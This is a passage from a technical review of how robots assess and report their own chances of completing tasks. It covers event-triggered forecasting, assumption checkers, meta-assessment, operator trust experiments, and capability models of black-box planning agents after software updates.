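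The short patch of clay delays the robot by only three seconds, so missing it does the operator no harm if the robot has ten seconds to spare. If the robot has two seconds to spare, it will be late without any warning. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir therefore suggest a higher threshold for a rover on Mars than for a food delivery robot in San Francisco, where needless reassessments would delay the meal.

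The predicted spread matters as much as the threshold. In simulations by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, the MQA averaged 0.88 when the robot's model was accurate. A correctly predicted spread would give an average of 0.5 for one quantity, and less for the lowest of several, so the robot stayed much closer to its predicted path than the model implied. A spread that is too wide makes needless forecasts rare but delays the detection of real changes. For the threshold experiment, the researchers set a minimum spread of 1 metre, because a few nearly identical rollouts could otherwise make a trivial deviation look highly unusual.

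### Sandbags, a wall and a cardboard box

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir first tested the monitor in a simulated area of 4 by 10 metres, with a robot based on the Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research robot. The robot followed a fixed path and stopped at obstacles, but could not drive around them. In one condition, it crossed a zone that halved its speed and disturbed its movements, and its model included this zone. In another, it crossed the same zone, but the model did not include it. In the last, an unexpected wall blocked the path.

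The researchers then repeated the test with a real Jackal, which drove about 4 metres per run. Sandbags served as the rough ground and a large cardboard box as the wall. Each condition had 20 runs in simulation and 20 in the laboratory.

| Condition | Mean MQA, simulation | Mean MQA, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
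| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The first two rows show that the MQA responds to wrong predictions rather than to difficult ground. A robot that crawls over sandbags as slowly as its model predicts does not trigger a new forecast, because the earlier one already allowed for the delay.

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant, but the unexpected sandbags lowered the score much less on the real robot than the rough area had in simulation. These figures are averages over whole runs, including the seconds before the robot reached the obstacle, so they don't show whether a particular threshold would have triggered a forecast. They suggest that a threshold chosen in simulation needs to be checked again on the real robot.

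### Accuracy and cost

The experiment on thresholds took place only in simulation. The robot had to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving time, and its path led over the rough area and then into the wall. Its model initially contained neither, but the robot could sense each within 2 metres and add it. Each forecast used ten rollouts. For comparison, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir also computed a forecast at every time step. This periodic forecast began high, fell at about 20 seconds when the robot sensed the rough area, and was close to zero after about 40 seconds, when it sensed the wall.

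Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tried seven reassessment thresholds from 0 to 1. At 0 the robot makes only the forecast before departure, and at 1 it reassesses almost continuously. Higher thresholds kept the reported score closer to the score from periodic reassessment (the correlation between threshold and squared error was −0.75) but took up more of the task time (a correlation of 0.86). They found that a threshold close to zero was a good compromise.

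One MQA check took 0.003 seconds on average, and one full forecast took 46 seconds. In a one-minute drive, 60 checks take about 0.2 seconds in total, whereas 60 full forecasts would take 46 minutes. Running only two full forecasts, one for each obstacle, would take about a minute and a half. The three needless forecasts in the example with a threshold of 0.05 would add more than two minutes.

The accuracy result measures only how much information the robot loses by forecasting less often, because its error is the distance between the event-triggered score and a score that the same simulator produces more often. Like the drone study, the experiment does not compare the forecasts with later results.

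Conlon and colleagues did count results in an earlier simulation in 2023. A delivery robot chose among three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid, with craters that could break it and dust that disturbed its steering. Some robots chose at random, some used a single GOA forecast before departure, and some used ET-GOA with a threshold of 0.05. Each group attempted 100 deliveries with an accurate map and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten time steps.

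With the accurate map, the single forecast worked as well as ET-GOA, and both led to more deliveries than random choice. When the obstacles moved, ET-GOA led to significantly more deliveries than either the single forecast or random choice. In a separate experiment, its score fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared, so an operator could also learn that a task had become easier.

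The robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones in view rather than its position. This gave it time to choose another destination before it hit anything, whereas a position monitor reacts only after the robot has slowed or stopped. But the test conditions favoured ET-GOA, because the forecasting simulator had exactly the same rules of motion as the simulated world. The robots without ET-GOA also could not change their destination, so the test doesn't show whether a simple rule, such as heading for the destination with the fewest visible craters, would have done equally well.

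### When a new forecast repeats the old mistake

Detecting a wrong prediction does not correct the model that produced it. Suppose the robot on wet clay has 10 metres to go and 30 seconds left. A mismatch triggers a new forecast, which starts from the correct position but still uses a speed of 0.5 m/s. It predicts arrival in 20 seconds and gives a high score, though the robot will need 40. A few seconds later the robot has fallen behind the new forecast, which triggers another with the same error. An operator who sees several triggers, each followed by the same good score, should suspect the model.

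Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir avoided this problem in the threshold experiment by giving the robot a sensor that recognized the rough ground. In the laboratory they put machine-readable tags on the obstacles. They acknowledge that outside the laboratory a robot has to detect and understand an obstacle before modeling it. A concrete block and a cardboard box may be the same size, but a robot can drive over the cardboard more easily. They suggest that the supervisor could supply such missing details.

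*D-World* (2026) describes a robot controller that can revise its simulation model between movements. The software simulates each short movement before allowing it, and allows it only if the simulated result respects the robot's limits and matches the result expected in the plan. After the movement, new measurements show whether the real scene matched the simulation. The software can then adjust some of the model's parameters, but it has to rebuild the model if it has misidentified the kind of object it is handling or how the object's parts are connected.

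A surprising measurement can also come from a faulty sensor. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) proposes discarding sensor inputs that are too surprising under a learned model of the world. This helped systems keep working despite corrupted inputs in CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks. The approach is nearly the opposite of ET-GOA, which treats the measurement as correct and the forecast as doubtful. Discarding the input is sensible when mud covers a lens, but it could be dangerous if the surprising object is a real wall. A robot using either method needs further evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor, to tell these cases apart.

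Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir also ran ten live demonstrations of the whole ET-GOA procedure. They placed a box in the robot's path, the robot stopped, and the growing gap between its predicted and actual positions triggered a forecast of "very bad confidence". The supervisor, the study's first author, steered the robot around the box by remote control and handed control back. The next forecast was "very good confidence", and the robot finished the trip.

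The standard in the demonstrations was to arrive within 100 seconds, including the time spent on forecasts. A forecast took 46 seconds on average in the simulation experiment, so two at that rate would take 92 seconds. Stopping to reassess can therefore make the robot late when its schedule is tight.

### Tracking assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) starts with a list, made by its designers, of what each algorithm assumes, and does not simulate the rest of the task. One of the robots that Cao and colleagues studied had to drive to a charger, using one program to draw a map, another to plan a path and a third to control the wheels. The mapping program assumed, among other things, that the camera worked properly and that the robot was the only blue object. The planner assumed that nothing else moved, and the wheel controller assumed that the robot drove straight at the expected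 speed.

The designers write an *alignment checker* for almost every assumption, a small program that runs during the task and tests how well the assumption holds. They also add a few *progress checkers*, which measure things like average speed or the share of the distance covered. These can reveal a problem even if nobody has listed the assumption that failed.

The software then searches a library of earlier runs for the moments whose checker results are most similar to the current ones. For each of these moments it knows how much longer the rest of the run took than the planner had expected. If $t$ is the time already spent, $R$ the planner's estimate of the remaining time and $\eta$ the ratio from an earlier run, the predicted total time is

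$$\hat T=t+R\,\eta.$$

Suppose a robot has driven for 60 seconds, the planner expects another 100, and the limit is 220. The three most similar moments have ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by similarity. The predicted totals are 180, 210 and 260 seconds. The first two are within the limit and their weights add up to 0.8, so the forecast is an 80 per cent chance of success. Unlike a GOA score, this forecast is already a probability, and it can be checked against outcomes.

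Cao and colleagues tested the method on three systems:

| System | Task and standard | Runs used for training | Runs used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot | Reach the charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | 82 in two mazes | 82 in two other mazes |
| Simulated robot on a grid | Reach the goal within limits on moves and collisions | 1,650, with at most one error in the robot's model | 1,500, with two errors in the model |
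| Sawyer, a real robot arm | Arrange nine coloured blocks within 300 seconds | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings | 30, with the same mix |

For the wheeled robot, the researchers disturbed the camera image, changed the speed or made the robot pull to one side. The more violations the checkers detected per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. On all three systems, the predicted chance of success was on average much lower in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. The forecasts separated the two groups well by the halfway point. This happened much earlier for the wheeled robot and the arm, because overhead cameras showed the whole scene. The robot on the grid could sense only the adjacent squares, so it had to move before it could detect that its model was wrong.

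The baselines were two reduced versions of the method, one with only alignment checkers and one with only progress checkers. The progress-only version resembles what a dispatcher could do with a stopwatch, so it is a reasonable minimum to beat. Alignment checkers beat it early in the task, when a warning is most useful, and by a wide margin for the wheeled robot and the arm. Cao and colleagues did not run ET-GOA or another competing method on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether their method is better than ET-GOA.

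### Changes in the middle of a run

In the runs above, each fault was present from start to finish. Cao and colleagues also tried six scenarios with a sudden change:

| Change | Forecast from alignment checkers | Forecast from progress checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot: camera noise begins after 60 s | Falls at once | Falls slowly |
| Wheeled robot: camera noise ends after 60 s | Rises almost at once | Rises slowly |
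| Wheeled robot: wheel damage after 60 s | Falls only after a long delay | Falls only after a long delay |
| Grid robot: new walls after 15 moves | Falls for two moves, recovers, and reacts to collisions only at move 36 | Falls sharply after move 29 |
| Arm: camera colours and brightness change after 54 s | Falls quickly | Falls quickly |
| Arm: a person moves each block away for the first 60 s | Wrongly stays high | Predicts failure after 30 to 40 s |

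The damaged wheel made the robot drive in circles. This fault was on the list of assumptions, and the checkers detected it. The method still failed because the library contained only runs in which the robot pulled to one side less than half as hard. In many of those runs the robot had still arrived in time, so the forecast stayed high.

No training run included a person moving the blocks, and the checker that should have detected moving objects did not work as specified. The progress checkers had no information about the cause either, but their forecast fell after repeated failed grasps. It rose slowly once the person stopped, and the arm finished the task before the forecast had recovered.

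In the scenario with new walls, one alignment checker detected the change one move later. The forecast then recovered because the robot kept approaching its goal for a while. When the robot began hitting a wall repeatedly, no alignment checker covered collisions, but a progress checker counted them. The version that combined both kinds of checker gave the best forecast in this run, though it reacted more slowly to camera noise than alignment checkers alone. Each row describes a single example, so the table shows how forecasts can go wrong but not how often.

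The method takes a lot of programming. For the wheeled robot, the self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the programs that did the task. Cao and colleagues found that checkers for the sensors alone distinguished success from failure well early in the task, with far less code than the full set. But overlapping checkers can compensate for one another's errors. In one run with the arm, the lighting changed slightly after 20 seconds and two fragile checkers reported violations. Other checkers still found all nine blocks, the forecast stayed high, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

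Code written for one version of a robot may not suit the next. A new planner has its own assumptions, while the ratios in the library still describe the old planner's estimates. After such an update, a developer would have to review the list of checkers and collect new runs. Otherwise, the self-assessment will be as out of date as the claim it is meant to check. Cao and colleagues propose that widely used robot software come with a list of its assumptions or ready-made checkers.

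### A forecast about the forecast

A forecast from an unfamiliar situation deserves less trust than one from a familiar situation, even if both give an 80 per cent chance of success. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses four pieces of information:

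- the average distance between the current checker results and the most similar ones in the library
- the probability that the first model gives to the outcome it predicts
- the time spent so far, as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task the robot has completed.

They measured discrimination with AUROC and calibration with the *expected calibration error*, for which zero is the best value. To compute this error, they sorted the forecasts into ten equal ranges of probability and took the difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each range. They then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each range.

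| Model | AUROC, wheeled robot | Calibration error, wheeled robot | AUROC, Sawyer arm | Calibration error, Sawyer arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First-level model with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The AUROC values in the last row measure something different from those above it. The first-level model is scored on how well it ranks successful moments above unsuccessful ones, and the second-level model on how well it ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. So the rise from 0.774 to 0.948 doesn't mean the arm's forecasts of success improved by that amount.

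The second model's estimate could be used to improve the first model's predictions. For example, if the first model predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 10 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of success is 10 per cent. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich leave the best way of combining the two models to later work.

Platt calibration is a simpler option for an operator who only wants better calibration. It fits a curve that converts the first model's probabilities into more accurate ones, and for the wheeled robot it also reduced the error to 0.7 per cent. However, it keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot identify which forecasts of 80 per cent are doubtful. The second-level model can do this because it also uses information other than the probability.

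The distance to earlier examples should help with cases such as the person moving the blocks, where the library contains nothing similar. The arm's data included only normal runs and camera faults, so the experiment doesn't test this. When the distance was removed, the arm's AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.912, which is some evidence that the distance helps even with familiar faults.

The effective sample sizes are smaller than the reported ones. The arm's test set had 5,612 samples, but these are moments within runs, and consecutive seconds of one run are much alike. The earlier study describes only 60 runs of the arm without a sudden change. Relying on the second-level model for a new robot would require test runs that the models had never seen, preferably with new kinds of fault.

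### Gaps in both methods

Suppose the pavement robot's parcel falls off but the robot keeps to its route and schedule. ET-GOA misses the loss if it monitors only position. AAT's progress checkers register normal progress towards the address, so AAT also misses the loss unless somebody has written a checker for the parcel. In both methods, designers decide in advance which measurements matter.

*Can I do it* (2024) describes a plan to organize this knowledge in a database. Engineers describe what each robot component needs to work and how accurate its output is. The robot could then learn how likely a behaviour is to succeed with components of a given quality, and switch to another configuration when performance drops. This could make a degraded camera easier to handle, but the method would still depend on engineers listing every requirement.

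A robot's software can also add checks after a failure. *iAm.md* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes and revises a robot's code, using a map of the objects around the robot and a document describing the robot's configuration. When an action shows that an assumption was unsupported, the agent changes its checks and keeps them for later requests. With the document, the agent completed its first task in about 50 minutes, and 4 of 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without the document, it ran out of time after 110 minutes, and all 19 attempts failed.

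That comparison supports giving the agent the document, but it does not measure how well the checks predict success. Learning from failures also does less harm when an arm drops a block than when a vehicle hits a pedestrian. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the next challenge as detecting when a robot's model leaves out something consequential. For example, it suggests that a robot could inspect the surrounding objects after repeatedly failing to find a workable grasp. It also proposes testing whether robots recognize the limits of their models, which requires including tasks the models cannot already represent.

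ET-GOA may also be too slow for some hazards. A robot that begins to tip over on a kerb may have less than a second to react, but ET-GOA checked the MQA only once a second, and the forecast that followed took 46 seconds. A robot facing a fast hazard needs an immediate safe response, such as braking. Engineers call this runtime assurance when a monitor triggers the response automatically. Once the robot has stopped, it can work out its chances of finishing the task. In the demonstrations, the Jackal halted in front of the box before the forecast began.

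A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air to wait 46 seconds for a forecast. AAT may suit an aircraft better because it looks up earlier runs instead of simulating new ones. But somebody would first have to collect those runs, including flights with faults. Cao and colleagues also tested AAT on the wheeled robot, the grid robot and the arm, all of which could stand still without falling.

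## Operators who receive a robot's report on its limits

An operator who reads a robot's forecast must decide whether to send the robot, steer it remotely or cancel the trip. To find out whether the forecast helps, researchers can ask people how much they trust the robot, or record how often they leave it in control. The first method measures trust, which is a person's willingness to depend on the robot, and the second measures reliance, which is what the person actually does. The two can differ, as when a dispatcher rates a robot poorly on a questionnaire but still sends it because nobody is free to drive.

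### An experiment with 155 online participants

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, measured both. They recruited 155 people aged 23 to 77 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide. They could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task. Under automatic control, debris could push the robot onto a neighbouring square, and a crater ended the task in either mode. The map showed hazards only near the robot and in areas it had already explored.

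In some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's self-assessment, for example "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The software chose one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", using an earlier version of the drone's outcome score. Every participant also did tasks without a report. The researchers randomly varied two things between participants:

- The reports were either informed, meaning that they came from 100 simulated runs, or random.
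- The robot either followed its planned policy or, about half the time, chose its move at random.

Participants did not know which versions they had. They started each task with five points, which counted towards a cash bonus. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and 0.1 for each manual move. If $p$ is the robot's chance of success, leaving it alone left them with $5p$ points on average and aborting left them with 2, so aborting was better than leaving it alone only when $p$ was below 40 per cent.

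To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues counted the moves made by the robot, $a_r$, and by the participant, $a_p$:

$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{a_r-a_p}{a_r+a_p}.$$

The value is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. With 30 robot moves and 10 manual ones, it is 0.5. For stated trust, participants answered questions about the robot's reliability and capability after each set of four tasks.

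| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned driving against partly random driving | Task outcome | Fewer failures (V = 0.35) |
| Planned driving against partly random driving | Stated trust | Higher for reliability (d = 1.0) and capability (d = 1.13) |
| Informed report against no report | Task outcome | Fewer failures (V = 0.22) |
| Informed report against no report | Stated trust | No significant change in reliability (p = 0.25) or capability (p = 0.06) |
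| Favourable against unfavourable informed report | Control proportion | Higher (p < 0.0001) |

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical variables are associated, from 0 to 1. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and a d of 1 is large.

Informed reports reduced failures, though perhaps by less than the published effect size (Cramér's V) suggests. The reported test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a V of 0.15, which is about what a drop in the failure rate from 30 to 17 per cent between two equal groups would produce. Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been cancelled trips rather than successful ones.

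The reports changed what participants did much more clearly than what they said about trust. Participants took over more often after "bad" and "very bad" reports, although they still used some automatic control in those tasks. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made people think about the robot's driving rather than the quality of its reports. A simpler explanation may be that accurate reports should raise reliance on easy tasks and lower it on hard ones, and these changes can cancel out in a questionnaire that covers four tasks at once. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a conference paper from later that year, lists increased trust among the benefits of such reports, but the tests in the table give that claim little support.

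The p-values are only approximate. One test covers 1,237 observations, close to the 1,240 tasks that 155 people would complete at eight each, so it apparently treats tasks by the same person as independent, which they are not. The "informed" reports may also have been wrong for some participants. They came from simulations of the planned policy, and Conlon and colleagues describe no separate simulations for the robot that moved partly at random. If the reports were the same for both robots, the experiment probably understates the benefit of accurate ones.

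Participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. The statistical test pools random and informed reports, which weakens the evidence for this. A participant who receives an informed report may take over because the map shows craters, not because of the report. Random reports have no connection with the map, so testing them separately would isolate the effect of the report itself.

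### Accepting or cancelling a delivery

Israelsen and colleagues summarize an experiment in which 255 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw randomly generated road maps and decided whether to authorize or cancel each of the doughnut truck's deliveries before it left. Their pay rose with each successful delivery. It fell a lot if they approved a trip and the motorcycle gang caught the truck, and a little if they cancelled. Some participants saw verbal reports on the likely outcome, the quality of the planner, or both, while a control group saw neither.

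Participants with both reports completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups and expressed slightly more trust. The number of deliveries is not enough to judge their decisions, because a participant who approved every trip would complete many deliveries but also lose many trucks.

Israelsen and colleagues regard the small rise in trust as a good sign. The task was difficult and the truck often had poor chances, so a large rise could have meant that people were impressed just by getting a report. They also cite the live demonstrations with the Jackal robot as a participant study with similar findings, but the only supervisor in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* was its first author. The researchers left full studies with human subjects to later work.

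### A robot with a jammed gripper

A robot can also give its warning in conversation. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Tufts University for the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The software stores success rates for each action under several conditions, such as normal operation, a jammed gripper and a loss of motor power. It estimates a plan's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of the steps. If recent results fit another condition better, it switches to the rates for that condition. After the gripper fails to close on a screw, the robot can therefore warn that it cannot grab a gearbox cover before trying to do so.

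Twenty online participants watched videos of five versions of the robot, each of which had a jammed gripper and was told to pick up a parts tray. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

| Version | Behaviour | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails without comment | 2.33 |
| B | Fails, then reports that it cannot pick up the tray | 2.73 |
| C | Fails, then gives the jammed gripper as the reason | 3.82 |
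| D | Warns in advance, then scoops up the tray when told to | 4.01 |
| E | Warns in advance and offers to scoop up the tray, then does so | 4.53 |

Participants trusted C, D and E significantly more than A and B, with no significant differences within either group. Both versions that warned in advance also succeeded, so their scores don't show how much the warning contributed. Comparing B with C is fairer because both fail and admit it, but the explanation in that comparison comes after the failure. Everyone saw A first, which may have affected its score.

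The introductory video had shown a researcher jamming the gripper, so participants knew that C's explanation was right. No version gave a wrong explanation, so the study can't show whether people would trust a false one just as much. Thierauf and colleagues used a questionnaire called the Reliance Intention Scale, which recorded what participants said they would do. The participants only watched videos and never had to depend on the robot.

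### From a correct assessment to a bad decision

Norton and colleagues divide the exchange between a robot and a person into four stages and propose measures for each. In their example, a Fetch robot fills bins with parts for someone who assembles gearboxes.

1. *Self-assessment:* the robot computes a low chance of picking up a bin full of screws.
2. *Communication:* it tells the person that it will probably drop the bin.
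3. *Human understanding:* the person hears the warning but doesn't know the reason for it, and asks.
4. *Robot perception of the human:* the robot registers the question and prepares a more detailed answer.

The exchange can then return to the communication stage, or to self-assessment if the person has changed the task, for instance by removing half the screws. A robot that cannot perceive people's reactions skips the last stage.

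Suppose the pavement robot correctly computes a 60 per cent chance of delivering medicine before a deadline. Its message may read "fair confidence" and leave out the deadline, or may arrive after the dispatcher has assigned the job. Norton and colleagues separate human understanding into perception, comprehension and projection. The dispatcher may overlook the message, mistake 60 per cent for the chance of reaching the address at all, or understand the figure without foreseeing that a late delivery would leave the customer without medicine.

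Errors at the last stage are less obvious. If the customer accepts a delay of an hour and the robot's software doesn't register this, it will keep reporting 60 per cent for a deadline that no longer matters. The dispatcher may then send a van unnecessarily.

In the grid-world experiment, random reports corrupted the self-assessment but left the wording and display unchanged, so participants could not tell from the message that anything was wrong. Asking them what a label means would test their understanding but would not reveal this error. Norton and colleagues describe their measures as a starting point because researchers have validated some of them much less than others.

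### Labels or numbers

Labels are quick to read, but their meaning depends on cut-offs that the operator may not know. For a mission that can only succeed or fail, an 80 per cent chance of success would be "good" and a 20 per cent chance "bad" under the cut-offs of the 2022 experiment. Under those in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the same chances would be "very good" and "very bad". An operator who moved between the two systems could easily misread a report.

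A label can also be too coarse for the decision an operator has to make. With the 2022 cut-offs, "very good" covers 87.5 to 100 per cent. An operator who needs at least 95 per cent, because losing the robot would end the mission, cannot tell from the label whether to send it.

The Fetch robot reported numbers, such as 0.77 for picking up a large gear and 0.83 for a small one. An operator can compare these with each other and with a minimum she has set. But 0.77 could come from 10 successes in 13 attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 95 per cent, or from 770 in 1,000, with an interval of about 74 to 80 per cent. Showing the number of attempts would let her tell these cases apart. The three experiments did not compare labels with numbers, so they don't settle which leads to better decisions.

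### Updates and workload

Each update to a report takes some of the operator's attention. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot in the earlier example made three needless forecasts a minute on firm ground. If each one produced a message that took ten seconds to read and judge, one robot would occupy half the operator's time and two would occupy all of it.

The software could instead update the forecast in the background and alert the operator only when the result would change her decision. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests that a report of "fair" confidence could prompt the operator to watch more closely without taking over.

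When a robot reports matters as well as how often. If it warns of a failure expected in 20 seconds, and the operator needs 5 seconds to read the warning and 10 to take control, she has 5 seconds left to prevent the failure. Norton and colleagues include communication time, comprehension time and workload in their list of measures. Researchers could record these three together to find a suitable update rate.

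### When a confident report is wrong

Thierauf and colleagues cut the power to a real robot's motors by pressing the emergency stop, which the software did not detect. When asked for its chance of approaching a screw, the robot answered 1.0. It gave a chance of 0.0 for fetching a gearbox part only after it had failed to carry out movement commands. The first answer was a reasonable summary of past attempts, but it no longer applied to a robot without power.

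The harm from a false report depends on what the operator can lose. Under the grid-world experiment's point system, a robot with a 20 per cent chance of success earned 1 point on average if left alone, while aborting earned 2. A participant who trusted a false "very good" report would therefore lose 1 point on average. A false "very bad" report could do more harm, because aborting a task with a 90 per cent chance of success gives up 2.5 points on average. But if the robot is expensive or people are nearby, unjustified confidence will usually be the worse error.

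A report may also affect how operators judge themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a study of decisions made with AI assistance, participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. This effect did not depend on how accurate they were, and some of it remained when they later worked alone. Immediate feedback on results reduced the effect. The study did not involve robots, but an operator who takes over from an overconfident robot may likewise be too confident in her own driving.

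### Trained operators and longer missions

Experiments with online participants can show whether people understand a report and respond to it, but they are weaker evidence of how an experienced crew would use one. The grid-world participants had one practice round and then worked in sets of four tasks, so they had little chance to discover that a robot's reports were random. An operator who used the same robot for months could learn to discount bad reports, but she might also ignore good ones because she preferred her own judgement. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

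Some real operators, such as soldiers who have just completed the ten-day course for the Raven drone, may be closer in experience to the online participants than to an experienced crew. But these soldiers would have other duties during a mission, while the participants had one simulated robot to watch and could lose only a small bonus.

A test with regular operators would need a long series of missions, some with accurate reports, some with inaccurate ones and some with none. It would also have to count needless takeovers, because an operator who always drives the robot manually will never see it fail under its own control.

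## Planning agents re-examined after a software change

Suppose a rover's manufacturer installs new planning software overnight. The operator has tested only the previous version. Repeating all the tests could take weeks, although the rover can probably still do most of what it could do yesterday. The release notes may be incomplete, and if the software contains a trained neural network, even its developers may be unable to list what has changed.

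Siddharth Srivastava, Pulkit Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University have developed methods for assessing what an autonomous system can and cannot do. The assessor treats the rover as a *black box*, giving it tasks and recording the results, usually in a simulator, without reading its code.

### A capability model of one rover action

The assessor produces a *capability model*, which lists each of the agent's actions with its preconditions and effects. A precondition is a fact that must be true (or false) before the agent can carry out the action. An effect is a fact that the action makes true or false.

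Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, describe a rover that could collect a rock sample with a half-charged battery but needs a full one after an update. Here is a simplified model of that action:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The rover is at the rock and carries its analysis instrument | The rover is at the rock, carries its analysis instrument and has a full battery |
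| Effects | The rover has a sample, its store is full and its battery is no longer full | Unchanged |

Mission planners who still used the old model would send a half-charged rover to a rock and get no sample. Nayyar and colleagues warn that this could jeopardize several missions before anyone noticed the cause.

The model covers two parts of a capability claim, the conditions and the outcome. It has no reliability figure because it treats the action as certain to work whenever the preconditions hold. It also omits time limits unless someone expresses them as facts.

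### From keystrokes to capabilities

For some agents, a list of actions explains very little about what they can do. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) uses a computer game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which a character called Link has to defeat a monster called Ganon, collect a key and escape through a door. The software that controls Link has five actions, the keyboard keys W, A, S, D and E, and nobody can tell from this list whether it can defeat Ganon.

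In a tutorial, the group's laboratory (AAIR Lab, 2025) calls the keystrokes the agent's *functionality* and uses *capability* only for what the agent's planning and learning algorithms can do with them. An update can therefore add or remove capabilities without changing the five keys.

The discovery method has four steps:

1. The assessor gives the agent random tasks and records every state it passes through.
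2. A program translates these states into the user's vocabulary, which has facts such as "Ganon is alive" and "Link has the key". Many screens with different pixels become the same state.
3. Each change from one translated state to another becomes a candidate capability. The program replaces particular objects with variables, so an example from cells 5 and 6 becomes a rule for any two cells.
4. The program fills in the missing preconditions and effects by testing whether the agent can get from one chosen state to another.

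For example, the program may need to check whether the monster has to be alive at the start. It places Link next to a living Ganon and sets the goal of reaching a state without Ganon. Link succeeds, which rules out a model in which the monster must already be dead. In the finished description, a player next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is dead and its cell is empty.

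Verma and colleagues tested the method on four games, using agents that followed hand-written rules and agents that searched for a solution. The rule-following agents needed more tests in almost every case because they often failed to reach intermediate states that did not fit their rules. These failures belong in the model because an operator wants to know what the current software can do, even if better software could do more with the same keys.

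They also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 84 people. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read descriptions of six discovered capabilities. Both groups then chose the sequence that would lead from one game state to another. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and gave more correct answers. But the keystroke group had a harder task, because working out a route in single keystrokes is laborious. The study does not show whether the discovered descriptions are better than a short manual by the game's developer.

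### Conditions and probabilities from queries

The Zelda method assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, but a real gripper sometimes slips. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) therefore allows an action to have several possible outcomes. Its example is a café robot that can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. In the model, the attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time, drains the robot's charge 20 per cent of the time, and changes nothing the other 10 per cent.

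Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE) starts from the names of the robot's capabilities and a vocabulary of facts. For each fact, it considers three possible preconditions: the fact must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. It does the same for effects. It then tests the robot until only one possibility remains for each precondition and effect.

Each test, called a *query*, consists of a starting state and instructions for the robot that can branch. For instance, the robot may have to pick up an item if its arm is empty, carry the item to the dishwasher if it isn't there yet, and put it inside on arrival. There are far too many queries to try them all, so QACE uses planning software to find one for which two of the candidate models predict different results.

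Suppose the assessor must determine whether the robot needs charge to move. QACE first instructs a charged robot to move, and it does. This rules out the model in which the robot can move only without charge. QACE then gives the same instruction to an uncharged robot, and it stays where it is. This rules out the model in which charge doesn't matter, so two queries are enough to determine the precondition.

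QACE estimates the probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. Verma and colleagues ran each query five times, and an outcome with a 20 per cent chance has about a one in three chance of not occurring in five attempts. QACE reduces this risk by pooling the attempts from all its queries. With 14 attempts, the chance of missing this outcome is less than 5 per cent. Reaching the same assurance for a fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 attempts. An assessor should therefore not treat a model learned from a few dozen attempts as a complete list of what can go wrong.

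The tests of QACE used five simulated systems: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent that can get a flat tyre, an emergency robot and a controller for several lifts. QACE learned its model of each system from a single problem with at most seven objects. On test problems with more objects, the difference between the learned and true probabilities was close to zero for all five systems.

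QACE was faster than GLIB, an earlier method that learns by setting the agent distant goals, on three of the four systems used to compare them. GLIB was slightly faster on the fourth, the warehouse robot. QACE also needed at most 4 per cent as many samples as one version of GLIB to match the accuracy at which that version levelled off. The two were not compared on the café robot, whose planning system was incompatible with GLIB.

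### Limiting the questions to what may have changed

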